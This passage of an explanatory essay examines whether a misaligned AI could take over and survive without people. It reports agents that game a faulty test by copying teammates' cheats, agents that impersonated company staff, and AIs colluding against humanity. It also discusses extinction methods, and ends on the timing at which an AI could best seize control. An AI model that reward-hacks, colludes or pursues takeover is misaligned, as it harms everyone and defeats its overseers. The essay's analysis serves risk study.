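Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, and that slower progress would leave more time for defence. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI technology to spread. Kapoor and Narayanan think that rivals, especially governments, can match the most advanced systems within months. That would keep the gap small, but a rival's AI helps people only if it does what they want.

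### Would other AIs resist or join in?

Lukas Finnveden, who also co-wrote the coups report, suggests in the same discussion that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another reader thinks one of them might side with people instead. If three AIs would each get a third of the world's future resources, people could offer one of them 80% to help defeat the other two. Since (1/3)/0.8 is about 0.42, that AI would do better to accept if its chance of receiving the 80% was more than about 42% of its chance of receiving a third by joining the others.

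Neither side could trust the other. A third reader argues that people could not enforce the deal, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Finnveden doubts that people would make a believable offer of that size. The AIs might have trouble trusting one another too, but they might find it easier than people would to check one another's promises.

Tests of current AI systems offer some evidence on a simpler question, whether AI agents keep to a rule when their teammates break it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that just returned the answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the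 fault. The figures below come from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
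| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. In the next round 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did, or 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

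These results weaken the hope that copies of an AI will keep one another honest, but copying a trick is a much smaller step than joining a conspiracy. Every correct solution failed, so a teammate's cheat showed the agent the only method that worked, and the "accepted" label looked like permission. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, and about four-fifths of the agents were copies of a single model. Nobody knows whether agents would copy a teammate as readily if it were seizing control of something.

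Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixture of models might therefore be a better check than many copies of one. But it would be hard to know which model to rely on, because another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Honest agents made the most difference when they spoke up early. When agents could see one cheater's work and it carried no label, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning cut that number to 12, and a second warning cut it to two. If the same holds for more serious misconduct, AI systems could be a useful check on one another, but only if some of them object before the misconduct looks normal.

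### Which checks need upkeep

Some of these checks will continue whether or not anyone thinks about AI, but others will weaken unless people spend money or give up some efficiency to keep them.

| Check | What happens if nobody maintains it |
|---|---|
| Rivalry between countries, parties and companies | It continues, but also pushes each of them to give AI more work |
| Learning from attacks | It continues, as long as people notice the attack and survive it |
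| Refusal by soldiers and officials | It fades as machines take over their jobs |
| Multiple approvals | The signatures remain, but the people signing understand less |
| Defensive technology | Much of it arrives after the first serious harm |
| Other AI systems | They may resist or join in, depending on how companies train and combine them |

Ball's confidence is best justified for a takeover attempted soon, while people still do most of the work that governments and armies depend on. For later attempts, it relies on people maintaining the checks in the lower rows of the table. A ministry that wanted to be able to switch off its AI would have to keep paying enough trained staff to work without it, even in years when it never needed to switch the AI off. Governments already accept this kind of expense for armies and fire brigades, whose value is obvious, but it will be harder to defend a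 budget for officials who seem to do the same job as a cheaper machine.

### Acting on warnings

People can only repair a failing check if they notice it is failing. Warning signs would include an important task that no human could take back, several departments relying on the same AI, and agents going beyond their instructions, like those that impersonated Epoch AI's staff in October 2026. The warning has to reach someone with the authority to act. Preferably, that person has decided in advance how serious a problem must be before they stop using a system, because otherwise the people who benefit from the system can always ask for more evidence.

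Companies do act when a fault threatens their own product. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system for about $917. According to an article in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so Google's engineers added measures against cheating and ran the task again. They had a strong reason to, because cheating would have ruined the demonstration.

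Governments have been slower to prepare for harms that would fall on everyone. Writing in the same month, Kapoor and Narayanan said governments had been reluctant to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They blamed slow US federal policymaking, and said restrictions on AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society. The main new measure they discussed was a rumoured executive order under which companies would voluntarily let others evaluate models before release. They thought this could give defenders time to prepare if the government did it well.

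They are much more wary of emergency powers, which bypass the ordinary procedures that hold governments to account. This is dangerous because those procedures are also some of the obstacles an AI would face, and Hitler used an emergency decree to remove similar ones in 1933. But they also think governments that neglect resilience may have to take drastic action anyway, with less effect and at greater cost.

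## Would dependence on people and machines stop it?

An AI that overcame every government and rival would still run on hardware that wears out. Its chips need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people currently supply. It would also need money, the first of Ball's four obstacles, to pay for whatever it could not take.

### What keeps an AI running

Large computing clusters break down often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 graphics chips. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware faults caused 78% of them. With 100,000 chips, a failure would be expected every 18 minutes. In most large training jobs, one failure stops everything, and restarting a job with 100,000 chips takes up to ten minutes. The chips would therefore do useful work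 only 44% of the time. A design that lets one group of chips fail while the others keep working would raise this to 80%.

For an AI that was only running copies of itself, the hardware would be less fragile than these figures suggest. Software dealt with many of the interruptions automatically, and a failed server would stop only the copies running on it. But IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures. If machines broke for good at that rate and nobody replaced them, 54–78% would still work after a year, and 5–30% after five years.

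Electricity would run out much sooner. A data centre typically keeps enough diesel for a day or two of backup power. To run for longer, it needs a grid whose operators constantly match supply to demand, and power stations that people fuel and repair. If all these people disappeared, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks.

Advanced chips depend on very few places. In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, and South Korea had the rest. TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, but it still does most of its advanced work in Taiwan. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Much of the industry's very pure quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Those mines stopped work in 2024 when a hurricane flooded the area. An AI that controlled these sites could deny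 chips to its rivals, but a long closure at any one of them would also threaten its own supply.

Nobody has counted how many people today's AI depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra guesses that it is tens of millions, and Timothy B. Lee agrees. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. The number is so large because the work is spread around the world. If a factory needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't.

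### The case that it would fail

An AI that killed these people, or made enemies of them, would soon stop working. To fight them, it would also need factories, fuel and transport, which intelligence alone does not produce. It might design a better factory in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build it. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even though the need was desperate and the government paid for it. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses this as an example of how quickly industry can grow in an emergency.

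The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examined the extreme case of human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived it.

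| Method | Main difficulty for the AI | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone, and some people would probably survive the nuclear winter | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them | Likelihood unknown, but possible |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | Factories would have to make a few hundred million tonnes without anyone stopping them | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

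Killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The greenhouse gases are more dangerous because they could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and the amount required is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

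RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it without noticing its plan, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. It would need the last because it would still have to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed. By then, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down" (RAND, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

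Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but is not absurd to imagine. He opposes halting AI development, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety. His conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because the greenhouse gas scenario came close to refuting the team's hypothesis. Needing maintenance also wouldn't deter an AI that didn't care whether it survived. Such an AI might kill billions of people but fail to kill the last survivors.

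### Rule first, replace later

The best reply is that an AI could take control without killing the people it needed, as the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill all their new subjects. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI had that kind of control, it could take its time over any other goal, including human extinction.

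The bombing worked because the German army was already deep inside the country and could do the same to other cities. An AI would need a similarly serious threat, which means controlling weapons or the people who hold them. The example shows that a ruler can take over a working country with most of its workforce alive, though not that taking power is easy. Dictators have done this routinely. Stalin, for example, didn't need to build Russia's railways or know how to operate them before he could rule.

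People might go on working for an AI they hated. Most people under a dictatorship go to work, because they need the wages and their own families use the electricity and other services that workers provide. But workers also have some power over the ruler. In May 1974, workers who opposed Northern Ireland's government cut the output of the power stations. The British army could not run the stations without them, and the government fell after two weeks.

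The outcome was different in the occupied Netherlands, where about 30,000 railway workers went on strike in September 1944 to help the advancing Allies. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed and blocked food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. The strike lasted until the liberation, but around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. A ruler who can replace essential workers can survive a strike and make the population suffer for it.

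An AI could prepare replacements for workers before it had capable robots. Cotra describes people wearing head cameras and earpieces, who need no training because the AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks that, if people were willing, an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he hopes people would refuse. The AI's guidance would matter most in skilled jobs, because engineers who went on strike would have much less power if almost anyone could repair a transformer with its help.

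Still, an AI that ruled in this way would be easy to hurt. Unlike a human dictator, it would need electricity every second, and a small crew can cut the power cable to a data centre without blacking out the hospital next door. Workers could therefore attack the AI without harming their neighbours. To stop them, the AI would need human guards, who could turn on it as they could on any dictator.

Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. That seems right for a few years, particularly if the AI ruled through human proxies and many people did not realise it was in charge. It is much less convincing as an account of lasting control, because to last, the AI would have to get people to build the machines that would replace them.

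### Machines that people build anyway

An AI might not have to ask people to build the machines it needs, because they are already building data centres and robots for their own reasons. This weakens the objection about capital, since an AI that gained control of existing companies would take over their money and construction projects.

Robots are much further behind than data centres. Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output has been growing.

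| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

The humanoids matter most here, because they could in principle take over jobs designed for human bodies. But most can't yet do much useful work, and people buy them mainly for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière therefore don't trust the six-month doubling time.

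Cotra and Lee disagree about what is holding these robots back. Cotra thinks their bodies are closer to good enough than their minds. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body also heals and can work for decades, while a robot prototype may need repairs after a few days.

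Suppose robots became able to do most manual work, and demand for them surged at the end of 2027. Output would still take time to grow. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important type each year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so the current supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5–10 million.

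How many robots would then be working depends on how long each one lasts:

N = P × L

Here N is the number of working robots once production has been steady for a while, P is the number made per year and L is a robot's average working life in years. If factories made 10 million a year and each lasted three years, there would be 30 million, which is in the range of Cotra's guess about how many people AI depends on. If each lasted only a week, there would be about 190,000. A robot that worked day and night could replace several people, so an AI might need fewer than 30 million, but it could not manage if its robots constantly needed repair.

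These forecasts assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion. AI managers might be faster, and robots could help build more robots after the first few million. But companies may not want to automate everything. Lee expects it to be cheaper to have a specialised machine do 95–99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or fixing it when it jams. A business can stay profitable that way indefinitely. An AI that wanted to get rid of people would have to automate the last few per cent at a loss, and someone might question that decision.

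An AI would also have to control the robots to benefit from them. A large robot workforce would be less useful to any one AI if different companies' robots ran on different AI systems and people could switch them off. The danger is greatest if a few systems run nearly all the robots, because a ruler could then replace strikers everywhere at once, as the Germans did on a smaller scale in 1944.

### Rebuilding from scraps

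A bolder reply is that an AI would not need a working economy. In one thought experiment, everyone on Earth dies, leaving one AI as clever as John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with its own solar power and controls two robots. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and solar panels, and each chip they connect can run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years, and when one robot breaks, the other repairs it. The robots need not be sophisticated, since even cheap ones with no fingers can cook a meal under remote control. Eventually the copies learn to make chips by a method that is far slower than today's but uses simpler machines, and they compensate by building enormous numbers of those machines.

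No law of nature seems to forbid this. The usual objection, that the grid would fail within about two weeks, doesn't apply to an AI with its own solar panels. But the start would be precarious. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, while a 400-watt panel averages perhaps 80 watts over days and nights, so running one chip constantly would take about nine panels and a set of batteries. Today's leading models need far more than one chip.

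The robots would have to reproduce faster than they broke down. If each robot builds b new robots a year and lasts L years, their number grows only if b × L is more than 1. Robots that each build half a robot a year and last 18 months would die out, since 0.5 × 1.5 is 0.75. If they lasted three years, they would multiply. Scavenged motors and gears would make this easier at first, but the supply would shrink before the AI had a factory to make new ones. Learning to make them would take much trial and error, and some sceptics who accept that the AI could rebuild expect rebuilding to take centuries.

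The story also leaves out the AI's enemies. Some people would probably survive a real attack, and two robots guarding a few solar panels would not be hard to defeat. An AI that could rule a working economy would take an enormous risk by relying on this plan instead. The argument is mainly useful against the claim that an AI could never survive without people. Cotra mentions another possible shortcut, in which a superintelligence has people and robots in laboratories develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades, and the AI would need working laboratories in the meantime.

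### How soon could AI do without people?

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew attention to the debate between Cotra and Lee. Clark points out in *Import AI 462* that AI able to design its successors still needs data centres and electricity. Cotra calls AI that no longer needs any human help "self-sufficient AI". It would have enough control of mines, factories, power stations and robots to keep increasing its numbers if every human died.

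Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, and might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which Ball also considers an obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will learn the rest faster by reading and experimenting. Lee's point is strong against an AI that takes over suddenly, but weaker against one that has spent years working beside the experts. An AI that ruled people could also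 order the experts to teach it.

Forecasts of when AI could do without people vary so widely that earlier signs would help. Cotra proposes three in Planned Obsolescence, based on what would happen to an industry if its people or its machines disappeared. At *adequacy*, machines could keep up at least some production without people. At *parity*, losing the AI systems would slow the industry more than losing the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. No major industry has reached even adequacy; in farming, for example, the tractors would stop if all the workers disappeared.

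Adequacy in making chips, power and robots may matter more for takeover than supremacy. Before adequacy, an AI would eventually shut down if everyone refused to work. After it, the AI could survive, though with far fewer copies, and then rebuild. Clark describes progress towards self-sufficient AI as a measure of people's declining leverage. That leverage could fall a long way before reaching zero. An AI that needed 10 million people would have to run something like a country to keep them fed, housed and willing, while one that needed 1,000 could probably find enough who would work for money or out of fear.

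An AI that could choose when to take control would therefore have good reason to wait. Suppose it faced a 5% risk of losing power each year until it could do without people. If it seized control ten years before that point, it would have about a 60% chance of keeping power until then. If it let people do most of the automating and seized control only two years before, the chance would be about 90%. Waiting has its own risks, since its makers might retrain it or a rival might take control first. But if it waited successfully, shortages of workers, parts or money would hinder it much less.

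Dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that an AI could soon exterminate humanity and survive. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could rule, and it gets weaker with every job that machines take over. Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that try to become more self-sufficient, for example by secretly getting people to build infrastructure for them. That will be difficult because companies will be openly building robot factories and automated power plants at the same time. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining workers are, and the only certain way to find out would be for all of them to stop work.
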